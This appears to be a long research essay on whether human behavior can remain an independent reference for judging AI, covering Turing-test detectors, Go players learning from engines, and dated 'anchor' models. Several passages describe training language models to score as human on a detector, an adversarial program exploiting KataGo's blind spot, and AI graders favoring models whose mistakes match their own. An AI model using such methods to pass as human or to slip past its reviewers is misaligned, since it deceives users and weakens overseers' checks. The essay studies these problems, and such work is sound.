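Chess testers can use a player's rating to estimate how engine-like that player's moves should be. Writing has no similar measure, so people who judge whether a text is human rely on their own sense of how people write, and many get it wrong.

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, analyzed 557 games of a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a language model and tries to identify the person. The judges were right 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance. Hasan and colleagues also cite a 2025 result in which judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of comparisons with a real person, so the model fit the judges' idea of a human better than the real people did.

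An automatic classifier did better on the same conversations. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest what distinguished the people from the models, condensed its answers into 32 statements and kept the 16 that mattered most. GPT-5 then rated how well each statement fit a conversation, from 1 to 5, and the score was

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{16}W_iA_i+b,\qquad P(\text{human})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-S}}$$

where *Aᵢ* is a rating, and the weights *Wᵢ* and constant *b* come from fitting the formula to the Turing-test data. The classifier was right 77% of the time. The heaviest weight went to keeping replies brief and casual.

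The researchers then applied the score to 146 practice conversations between doctors and patients. A human played the patient in half of them, and an AI did in the rest. The score still ranked the conversations well, with a randomly chosen human conversation scoring higher than a randomly chosen AI one about 91% of the time. But the average human conversation scored −1.66, which the formula converts to a 16% chance of being human, so the original cutoff of zero would have misclassified a typical human patient as a machine.

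These false alarms happened because people talk differently in a medical interview than in a casual online chat. Changes in people's language over time could cause false alarms too. Suppose a detector's cutoff flags 1% of human texts from before ChatGPT. If people's average score then moves half a standard deviation toward AI text, the same cutoff flags about 3.4% of human texts. The changes in podcast vocabulary so far are small, so this shift may be larger than any that has happened. A detector that relied heavily on a few fashionable words would be affected most.

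Retraining a text detector is harder than retraining Regan's model, because the tester needs recent writing that certainly came from people. In the ICML experiment on peer review, some reviewers used language models despite the ban, so a tester who used their reviews as examples of human writing would train the detector partly on AI text. Collecting writing under supervision would solve this, but it is expensive, and people may write differently when watched.

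### Training a model to score as human

Hasan and colleagues then used their score as a training target. They had several models play 1,800 invented patients, scored the conversations, and trained seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring conversations. Scores improved across models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Training raised Qwen2.5-14B's automatic score, and people also found the trained version more human-like. In 326 comparisons, 69 participants played a doctor, chatted with two artificial patients and chose the more human-like one. The trained version won 61.8% of its comparisons and the untrained version won 53.6%, counting ties and uncertain choices as partial wins. No real person played a patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model could pass for a human.

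Brevity, the trait with the heaviest weight, changed the most. The trained model's ratings on several traits also varied less between conversations. A person who is brief with one doctor may ramble with another, but a score that adds up average traits doesn't reward that variety. Some weights even have the wrong sign. For example, natural, idiomatic phrasing lowers the score because of how the traits happened to combine in the Turing-test data.

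Training models on a human-likeness score makes it a weaker test, because the models can then show the measured trait without its usual cause. Suppose 60% of people give brief, casual replies, but only 15% of models do before this training. Such a reply then multiplies the odds that the writer is human by four. If training raises the models' share to 60%, the reply is no longer evidence either way, and at 90% it suggests a machine. The training could do this without changing the models' knowledge, goals or mistakes.

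Maia-3 also trains on what its test measures, which is how often it predicts human moves. The test is harder to game, though, because the model has to predict real decisions from games it hasn't seen. A chatbot can give short answers without predicting anything about people. Even so, training models to match human moves didn't give those that couldn't see the clock a human tendency to blunder under time pressure.

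### What the scores can still measure

A score with a fixed human reference can measure how much people's behavior has changed. Regan's model converts the quality of a set of chess moves into the rating a player in the 2010s would have needed to play that well. Players at a 1979 tournament in Montreal had an average rating of 2621, and the model rates their moves at 2575, with a margin of about 50. Today's elite regularly exceed 2800 on the same scale. Because an engine grades the moves, the rise could reflect better chess, more engine-like chess or both. A version of KataGo that imitates Go players of a chosen date allows similar comparisons.

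The scores are also useful for narrow questions. Someone designing a practice opponent can check whether it blunders as often as people do in the same positions with the same time left, and a tournament official can watch a player more closely if their match rate is unusual. Both uses involve comparison with today's players, so an up-to-date reference is better even if engines influenced it.

A claim that an AI has become more human-like needs to be tested against both older and recent human behavior. Suppose the same AI matches 45% of moves by players from 2015 and 55% of moves by players from 2026. The ten-point difference can't be due to any change in the AI. A new version that matched 55% of moves from both years would be better evidence that the AI had become more human-like, provided that its developers hadn't trained it on the test games.

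## Do people who learned from an AI still catch its mistakes?

People who have learned from an AI can still catch mistakes they know how to check themselves, but they are much less likely to catch mistakes in judgments they took from the AI. Superhuman Go engines have a blind spot that ordinary players can see even after studying with those engines for years. But in experiments with biased AI systems, people absorbed the bias and repeated it in their own answers. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether Go professionals picked up the engines' mistakes along with their good moves.

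### When copying improves the reference

An anchor is useful because people's judgment is good, so better judgment should make a better anchor. Suppose an AI notices that a common drug harms patients with a certain kidney disease. Doctors run a trial, confirm the harm and stop prescribing the drug to those patients. An updated anchor would push an AI away from prescribing it to them, while one frozen before the trial would push the AI toward it. The doctors' behavior is no longer source-independent, but they tested the AI's claim in a way that could have shown it was wrong.

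Something similar may have happened in Go, where professionals' moves, especially their novel ones, improved according to KataGo's evaluations. In an early version of their study of professional games, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) call the engines' moves "superior solutions", which is fair for most positions.

Some players also report learning general principles. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says people expected players to copy the engines' corner patterns, but what players really learned from the engines was that they can break off any pattern partway through when another part of the board matters more. Players can apply that idea in positions no engine has shown them. Shin Jin-seo makes a similar point in his autobiography, quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*. He distinguishes an engine's top recommendation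 from a truly brilliant move, which he says has to go beyond the engine's calculations, and describes real study as "aiming for an answer beyond the answer".

But a teacher and the world's best player are not typical. Professionals' corner patterns became much less varied after 2017, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that players mainly learned to be flexible.

Long before there were engines, weaker players also copied openings from masters without understanding them, so human players' judgments were never fully independent. But masters disagreed with each other, and one could exploit another's mistake. Players who all consult the same engine get the same answer, even when it is wrong.

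### What a second opinion is worth

The table shows how useful a person is as a check on an AI, depending on what they learned from it. As before, the AI is right 90% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time when working alone. Here, both answer yes-or-no questions.

| What the person does | Person is right | AI mistakes the person catches | AI is wrong when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
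| Judges alone, with unrelated errors | 80% | 80% | 2.7% |
| Copies the AI on half the questions | 85% | 40% | 6.9% |
| Copies the AI on every question | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Learns to judge better, with unrelated errors | 90% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Makes all of the AI's mistakes and as many of their own | 80% | 0% | 11.1% |

The people in the third and fourth rows are equally accurate, but one catches none of the AI's mistakes and the other catches nine out of ten. We can't tell them apart from a record of how often they are right or from an engine's grades. The person in the second row has become more accurate but less useful as a check. Drift can therefore improve the human reference while weakening it as a source of second opinions.

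In the last row, the AI is slightly more likely to be wrong when the person agrees with it than it is overall. The person disagrees only when the AI is right, so all of the AI's mistakes are on questions where they agree.

If the person copies a share *c* of the AI's answers and is right with probability *h* on the rest, agreement multiplies the odds that the AI is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{AI right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{AI wrong})}=\frac{c+(1-c)\,h}{c+(1-c)(1-h)}$$

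With *h* = 0.8, this factor is 4 for someone who copies nothing, which raises the odds from 9:1 to 36:1. The factor is 1.5 for someone who copies half the answers and 1 for someone who copies them all.

Asking more people helps only if they didn't all copy the same answers. If three people whose errors are unrelated all agree with the AI, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 64. If all three copied the AI on the same half of the questions, their unanimous agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the same as one such person's would, because they all agree mostly on questions they copied. The corner patterns that every Go professional now knows may be an example of this shared copying.

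### Why people defer

Deferring to a much stronger AI is often sensible. If the AI is right 99% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is wrong in only about 4% of their disagreements. A player who wants the best move should therefore almost always side with the AI. But a player who always defers to improve their play catches none of the AI's mistakes, including the 80% they would have flagged using their own judgment.

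Lee Sedol has compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*. Shin and colleagues argued that professionals improved because engine displays also showed the expected continuation. The essayist Henrik Karlsson connects their explanation to a theory that people learn skills by watching an expert work, which is difficult when the work happens inside the expert's head. He isn't sure he believes it. A continuation shows what is likely to happen next, but a player still has to work out why the engine rates the resulting position two points better than another.

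A Go teacher who worked at an online school from 2020 reported in 2026 that students secretly used engines in practice games that carried no rating and no prize. The teacher estimated that about half did so at least once, and one in ten regularly. Students who confessed typically said they had been stuck on a difficult move and had looked at the engine's answer out of curiosity or laziness. They felt they were still in control of their play and still learning. The teacher also noticed that people who suspected cheating tended to check the game with their own engine, and that the suspicious moves then seemed natural to them.

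This is one teacher's experience with amateurs, and the estimates depend on the teacher's judgment of which games looked assisted. Some readers objected that players have always borrowed moves from stronger players, and that imitation can be a step toward understanding. Another reader compared reviewing a game with an engine to reading a mathematical proof. Following each step is much easier than finding the proof, so a player who thinks the engine's move is obvious afterward may still miss it in the next game.

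Top players defer to engines too. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent can be almost certain that it has a follow-up ready. This affects the opponent's nerves and choice of strategy, so strong players try to avoid fights with engines. The assumption is usually correct, but it would also lead a player not to attack when the engine had overlooked the danger.

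### A mistake that people can see

Engines sometimes overlook danger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go engine KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. The program got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo's evaluation didn't show that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save it.

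People could learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer. It also worked on other superhuman engines, but less reliably.

The way Go engines learn helps explain how such a large gap could survive. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* describes how these programs train by playing copies of themselves. One part learns to predict the moves that a search recommends, another learns to predict who will win, and improvements in each make the search stronger. This works well for positions that come up in those games. But if neither copy tries to surround a ring, the program gets little practice at detecting that threat.

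In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against this weakness: training on positions people constructed to expose it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

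Professionals who trained on engines probably don't share this blind spot. The program that exploited it lost to amateurs, who would have fallen for the same trick if they had the same weakness. As beginners, players learn to count the free points around a group, long before they study with an engine. They also had little chance to pick up the error, because these rings rarely come up in the games people review. So people can copy an AI extensively and still keep their errors independent of the AI's in areas where they have their own way of checking.

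A program found the weakness, which is less reassuring. Professionals had been studying superhuman engines for about five years by then, apparently without discovering that a simple plan could beat the engines. People recognized the mistake when they saw it, but they hadn't looked for it.

Morse describes an online group that collects positions KataGo gets wrong, so that the engine can train on them. These positions usually involve very complicated questions of whether a group of stones will survive, which a person can settle by working through the moves one at a time. There is no comparable way to show that an engine has misjudged an opening by half a point, so that kind of error could spread through professional play unnoticed.

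### What Shin's victory shows

Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo in July 2026 is weak evidence that a player trained on engines can find their mistakes. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 to 18.5 points, so he could win without KataGo blundering. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and, as 观察者网 reports, won the third by 11.5. If the handicap was worth 18.5 points, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed him in both even though, as 羊城晚报 reports, it could not calculate during his turns.

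In the second game, Shin played a long, complicated corner sequence that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says Shin had memorized the correct moves from KataGo itself. This shows that copying an engine can help a player beat it, even if the player doesn't notice its errors.

Later in the same game, KataGo attacked, and Shin thought for a while that he was losing. He had to rely on his own calculation, and he calmed down and found the move he needed. Morse considers Shin a better calculator than KataGo across all three games. KataGo's great advantage, in Morse's view, is judging which of several playable positions is best, where a player may see three lines that seem to win by seven, eight and nine points and have no reliable way to choose.

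If Morse is right, strong players can still usefully check an engine's calculations but not its overall judgment, which is also what they have most reason to copy. This distinction rests on one teacher's reading of three games, but it fits the other evidence from Go. Professionals improved most in the opening, where calculation helps least, and the mistakes they report in KataGo are mostly ones they can demonstrate move by move.

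### People who take over an AI's bias

Outside Go, experimenters can build an AI with a known error and see whether people adopt it. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed participants sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. The first participants had a slight bias and answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated the bias and chose "more sad" about 65% of the time.

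New participants then gave their own answer to each question, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time, compared with about 11% when the other answer came from a person. Their first answers shifted too, from about 50% "more sad" before they interacted with the AI to about 56% afterward. They gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set of faces, so they had absorbed its bias. People who interacted with other people instead showed no such shift.

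In another of their tasks, participants who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate. Learning from AI can therefore improve or corrupt a human reference, depending on how accurate the AI is, and the participants weren't good at telling which was happening.

In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers examine images of tissue for signs of an invented disease. Some had help from an AI that consistently misjudged one type of image. After the help ended, those volunteers still made the AI's mistake more often than people who had never worked with it. If a hospital had then asked them to audit the AI, they would have approved many of its errors.

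People can also follow a biased AI without learning anything lasting from it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants. Participants working alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, in up to 90% of cases. They had the judgment to notice the bias but didn't use it once the AI had made a recommendation.

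The volunteers in these tasks had little experience and little means of discovering that the AI was wrong, whereas Go professionals have years of training and can lose a game through a bad move. That should filter out large mistakes, but not small ones that their opponents share. People who adopt a chatbot's moral or political views are closer to the volunteers, because they have nothing like a lost game to show them when they are wrong.

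### When one AI checks another

A second AI may seem like a better check than a person who has learned from the first. But AI systems share mistakes too. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often language models give the same answer beyond what their accuracy would predict. In simplified form, their measure is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

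where *c*ₒᵦₛ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑₓₚ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. It is zero for unrelated errors and 1 for models that always agree.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. When one model graded others, it gave higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for the graded models' accuracy. When a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers, it improved more if the two knew different things. A less accurate reviewer can therefore be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model it reviews.

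The same measure, κ, can compare a person with an AI. In the earlier table, the person who copied every answer and the one who learned to judge better were both right 90% of the time, but κ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. It is about 0.41 for the person who copied half the answers. A researcher who tracked κ as people used an AI could see their errors stop being independent of the AI's even while their accuracy rose. This requires questions with answers that don't come from the AI, which are easy to find in arithmetic and much harder to find in Go openings or ethics.

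### Telling understanding from deference

One way around this difficulty in Go is to study the mistakes of older engines. Professionals first studied Leela Zero, which is weaker than today's best engines. A researcher could find positions where Leela Zero recommended a move that a current engine, given a long time to search, rates as a clear mistake, then check whether professionals played those moves more often after 2017. If they adopted Leela Zero's bad moves as readily as its good ones, they were deferring to it, but if they adopted mainly the good ones, they were somehow filtering what they learned. The test would miss any mistakes that both engines share.

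The result would also show how much an updated anchor had weakened. Suppose players follow the engine in 40% of positions where its unusual move is good and 5% where it is bad. Under the earlier ceiling of ln(1/α), the engine's divergence from people could be at most 0.92 nats in the first group and 3 nats in the second, so the anchor would have relaxed mostly for good moves. If players followed the engine in 40% of both groups, the anchor would have relaxed just as much for bad moves.

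An experimenter could test individual players by slightly changing a familiar position, for example by adding a distant stone that makes the engine's usual move a poor one. A player who knows why the move works should notice that the reason no longer applies, but one who memorized it will probably play it anyway. Unlike the earlier tests for memorization, this one would catch players who had memorized corner patterns rather than whole-board sequences.

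Neither test shows whether players trust their own judgment when an engine contradicts it. To test this, an experimenter could show professionals a ring of stones that is about to be captured, ask who is winning, and only then reveal that KataGo gives the side about to lose it a 99% chance of winning. Players who missed the danger lack the knowledge to catch the mistake, while those who saw it and then switched to KataGo's answer have the knowledge but can't be relied on to use it.

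## Can a human reference be kept independent of AI?

A developer can keep a human reference independent of an AI by building it from records older than the AI. Such a reference can't drift, but it also can't improve, and it covers less of the present world every year. People who have had little contact with AI could provide a more current reference, but they are hard to find and may differ from everyone else in other ways.

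### A Go player from any year since 1800

Go has an unusually detailed reference for how humans played in different periods. In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a second neural network alongside their superhuman engine. According to the release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the network learned from a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods. Anyone can download it from KataGo's *Extra Networks* page.

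KataGo's documentation explains how the network separates play from before and after AlphaZero. Each amateur rank has one setting for the opening style of 2016 and another for the modern style. For professionals, the user picks a year from 1800 to 2023, and the network imitates games from around that year.

The developer's announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, gives the 3-3 invasion as an example. In this move, a player enters a corner where the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point and plays one line closer to each edge. In some early opening positions, the network's prediction of how often professionals invade changes very sharply between the 2017 and 2018 settings.

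*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) tested the network on 1,000 online games at each amateur rank. Most of the games were from before AlphaZero's style became popular, so the test used the 2016 settings. The network's first choice matched 40% of moves by weak players (16 kyu) and 56% by the strongest amateurs (9 dan). The setting for a given rank, or one close to it, usually predicted that rank's moves best.

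The network's probabilities were less accurate than you would expect from these match rates. People, especially weak players, tend to reply near the opponent's last move, but the network often predicted moves farther away. When Hsueh and Ikeda gave more weight to nearby moves, the match rate rose by 6.8 percentage points at 16 kyu and 1.5 at 9 dan. In one position, the probability of the move the player chose rose from 8% to 41%. The error may be partly due to how Hsueh and Ikeda ran the network. KataGo's analysis normally ignores earlier moves, and the documentation recommends changing this when imitating people.

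Hsueh and Ikeda also tested the professional settings on 1,000 games each from 2012 and 2022. The network matched 55.5% of the moves in the 2012 games and 56.6% in the 2022 games. Blending in the predictions of KataGo's self-taught network added 1.3 percentage points for 2012 and 2.0 for 2022. We would expect a larger gain for 2022 if professionals had started to play more like engines, but the difference is small and the study wasn't designed to test this.

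### Measuring drift with two settings

Hsueh and Ikeda always matched the setting to the year of the games. A researcher could measure drift by also using the 2012 setting on the 2022 games. The worse the 2012 setting did compared with the 2022 setting, the more professional play must have changed.

To find out whether play moved toward an engine, the researcher could give both settings the same positions and compare each with the engine's policy *A*:

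$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,H_{2012})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,H_{2022})=\sum_a A(a)\,\ln\frac{H_{2022}(a)}{H_{2012}(a)}$$

A positive result means human play moved toward the engine. Suppose in some position the engine invades the corner 60% of the time and plays a quieter move 40%. If the 2012 setting assigns these moves probabilities of 0.1% and 70%, and the 2022 setting assigns them 20% and 50%, human play moved about 3 nats closer to the engine.

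Both years should be compared on the same positions, so that changes in which positions arise don't distort the result. Comparing 2002 with 2012 in the same way would show how much play changes without superhuman engines. The two years should also be well away from 2016 and 2017, because each setting draws on neighboring years.

A single network was trained on games from all the periods, so its older settings may reflect some modern play, which would make drift look smaller than it was. The shared training also means that the 2012 setting isn't strictly source-independent of modern engines. A developer who needs a strict guarantee would have to train a separate network only on games from before 2016.

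### What a Go anchor from 2016 would forbid

The early 3-3 invasion in Go is a real improvement that a frozen anchor would penalize. Professionals used to avoid it because the invader gains only a small corner while the opponent builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Strong engines play it early in many positions, and professionals now consider it a good move there too.

KataGo's documentation includes a recipe for strong but human-like play that has the same form as piKL. It multiplies each move's human probability by exp(*u*/0.5), where a difference of 0.5 in *u* corresponds to about 25 percentage points in winning chances. Suppose the 2016 setting gives the invasion a probability of 0.1%, the modern setting gives it 20%, and the engine rates it two percentage points better than every alternative. The program then invades about 21% of the time if anchored to the modern setting,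 but only about 0.11% of the time if anchored to the 2016 setting, which effectively rules out a good move.

The designer could make the program with the old anchor invade half the time by weakening the penalty from 0.5 to about 0.006. But then any move the engine rated two points better than the alternatives would become about a thousand times as likely relative to them, including moves the engine had misjudged. The anchor can't separate the good moves from the misjudged ones, because it contains no information about why people in 2016 avoided a move.

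### Text from before chatbots

For language, the usual cutoff is late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including research papers, Reddit discussions, news, college essays and general web pages. The collection runs through December 2022, so it may contain a few weeks of ChatGPT's output.

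Other collections are narrower. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses 34,925 abstracts published in the journal *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018, so the newest predate ChatGPT by four years. *SlopShape* (2026) uses 2,250 company blog posts, three-quarters of them archived between 2020 and 2022. An earlier cutoff gives more protection from AI text, but the writing is less like today's.

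Old collections of human writing rarely contain what people would have written in the situation being tested. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared the writing of 18 language models with company emails from Enron, blog posts, tweets and programmers' chat messages. None of the people were responding to the requests the models received, and the blog posts and tweets had lost their paragraph breaks.

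With an old reference, a change in typing habits can also look like a difference between people and machines. Em dashes appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 words in the human collections, while the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. Roongta and colleagues warn that the gap may partly reflect the age of the texts and how people typed at the time. Compared with those texts, a person who uses em dashes today would look like a machine.

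Language models may also have trained on the old text. A model could then score as human-like by repeating memorized text, even though no AI had influenced the writers. *Represented but misread* (2026) reduces this risk by including articles from a local newspaper that, as far as its researchers knew, had never been available digitally.

A frozen anchor for language also needs a model that learned only from old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it were an earlier year, such as 2021, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from text published before 1930. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of older text.

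These models are independent of modern AI, but their cutoffs are much earlier than an anchor needs. A model with a 1913 cutoff would reproduce the attitudes of its time and have no information about computer passwords. Later cutoffs are better suited. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of dated models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Its developers wanted financial forecasts that couldn't use knowledge of the future, but the 2021 and 2024 versions could also serve as anchors from before and after ChatGPT.

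Researchers can measure how stale such a model has become. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) credits Lazaridou and colleagues with showing that a model's perplexity rises on text written after its training period, and that this rise should be compared with a control model's, since the later text may be harder for any model to predict. But the measure can't distinguish changes in the world from people coming to write like AI, because both make recent text harder for an old model to predict.

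Extending the old collections is also becoming harder. The creator of wordfreq, a database of word frequencies in many languages, stopped updating it partly because people now suspect that anyone gathering large amounts of text is building generative AI.

### People who have barely used AI

People with little exposure to AI could respond to situations that didn't exist in 2016 or 2022. But they may differ from everyone else for other reasons. Korean Go professionals in military service, for example, went without engines but also lost practice time.

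Records from before AI can help correct for this. Let *E* be the share of AI users who choose some option and *U* the share of non-users. An estimate of what the users would do today without AI is

$$E_{\text{before}}+(U_{\text{now}}-U_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose 60% of the doctors who now use AI recommended a certain operation before they started using it, and 80% do today. Among doctors who don't use AI, the share rose from 70% to 74% over the same period. Adding that 4-point rise to the users' original 60% gives an estimate that 64% of them would recommend the operation today without AI. AI would then account for 16 points of the users' 20-point rise.

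Comparing AI users with non-users works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, and if the non-users haven't learned from the users. The second condition is doubtful because people pass on what they learn from AI, including words and Go moves. A doctor who has never used a chatbot may still work with colleagues who use one every day.

Asking ordinary users to put AI away for an hour is easier, but it only prevents contamination and doesn't undo AI's earlier influence on them. In the experiment on moral dilemmas, participants' judgments were still shifted two weeks after they talked to a chatbot. Preventing contamination can also lower the quality of answers, as it did when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for workers on Mechanical Turk.

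Experts who haven't been exposed to AI are probably scarcest where AI is most useful. Few active Go professionals are likely to have avoided engines entirely, and any who did would probably play weaker openings than their rivals. Comparison groups can also become exposed later, as the Soviet chess players did once they could get computers.

### Recording who used AI

If researchers can't find people who haven't been exposed to AI, they can at least record how much AI each participant has used. They have to do this when they collect the data, because it may be impossible to find out later. *Represented but misread* compares messages by German students with AI-generated versions. Its researchers confirmed that every human message was exactly what a student had submitted, but they couldn't determine whether any student had used AI to write one.

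Many human baselines lack even basic information about how they were collected. In an audit of 101 benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images, *HumanVQA* (2026) found that only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. The audit covered details such as how researchers recruited participants and what screens the participants used, but had no separate entry for whether they had used AI.

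*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers without one to explain why and justify whatever they use instead. These details help a reader judge whether the comparison was fair, but to judge independence, the reader would also need to know when participants answered, whether they used AI during the test, and how much they had used it before.

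Dates are easy to record and useful even when participants don't admit using AI. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found a higher share of AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones. Almost any answer a detector flags in the earlier surveys is a false alarm, so researchers can use those surveys to judge how far to trust its flags in the later ones.

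Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose replacing separate baselines with one scale based on the whole world's population. If a share *p* of people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is

$$L=-\log_B p$$

With *B* = 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer has a difficulty of 2. Romero and colleagues estimate a suitable *B* for each kind of ability.

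Much of the human data that Romero and colleagues use is old enough to be free of AI influence, including international school tests from 2003, 2009 and 2011. But the people who took these tests don't represent the whole world, so the researchers use language models to estimate how today's world population would do. They checked this method by having models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. On one set of reasoning tests, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 when they used the subgroup's results unchanged.

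On an international mathematics and science test, the models seem to have made the estimates worse. Their predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results.

The method also reintroduces AI into a reference built from old human data. Although the test-takers were independent of AI, the difficulty scale depends on a language model's estimates. If the model estimates that 1% of people can answer a question when 10% really can, the question is rated at difficulty 2 instead of 1, and any AI that answers it looks more impressive than it should.

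### Keeping anchors from several dates

A developer could keep several dated anchors and treat disagreement between them as a warning. For example, the anchors could replace the hypotheses in Cohen and colleagues' imitator that asks for help.

In the corner invasion example, suppose the 2012 anchor gives the invasion 0.1%, the quiet move 70% and all other moves 29.9%, while the 2022 anchor gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. The lower probabilities for the three actions are 0.1%, 50% and 29.9%, which add up to 80%, so the system asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time. With two anchors, this share equals the total variation distance between them.

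Keeping the oldest anchor matters most when people and an AI move together in small steps. In the earlier example of assertive merging, human drivers moved 0.2 standard deviations each round. Two successive anchors would differ in about 8% of their probability, which a developer might dismiss as noise. After ten rounds, the first and last anchors would differ in about 68%.

Nobody seems to have tested this as a safety method. Anchors can also differ because one learned from more data or because the world changed, so a developer would need to know how much difference is normal. *Wieszcz-XIX* describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Comparing them could show how much anchors differ when chatbots have had little or no influence on their training text.

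A warning also doesn't show whether the newer behavior is better. The person who answers that question may have learned the behavior from the AI, so testing the behavior itself would be better.

### Choosing between independence and relevance

An old reference is most useful for preventing harms that people recognized long before AI. People in 2015 already avoided poisoning water supplies, and nothing they have learned from AI since then should have changed that. A reference from 2015 would make an AI less useful in some ways, but that may be acceptable where a catastrophe is possible. The reference still wouldn't reliably prevent harms that depend on newer technology, because its data contains no examples of people avoiding them.

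A recent reference is better when the AI has to fit in with people as they are now. For example, a self-driving car should follow current traffic laws, and a medical assistant should recommend current treatments.

A developer who needs both could freeze the anchor but allow exceptions for newer behavior that has passed an independent test, such as a clinical trial. In Go, people could test a new move by playing each other, without relying on an engine's evaluation, but this would be slow. If the move raised a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, they would need about 4,900 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

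This wouldn't work for moral views, which have no such test. If most people came to accept something they had rejected in 2022, a developer could not tell from their behavior whether they had good reasons or had only picked up the view from a chatbot. An anchor from 2022 would hold the AI to the older view either way.
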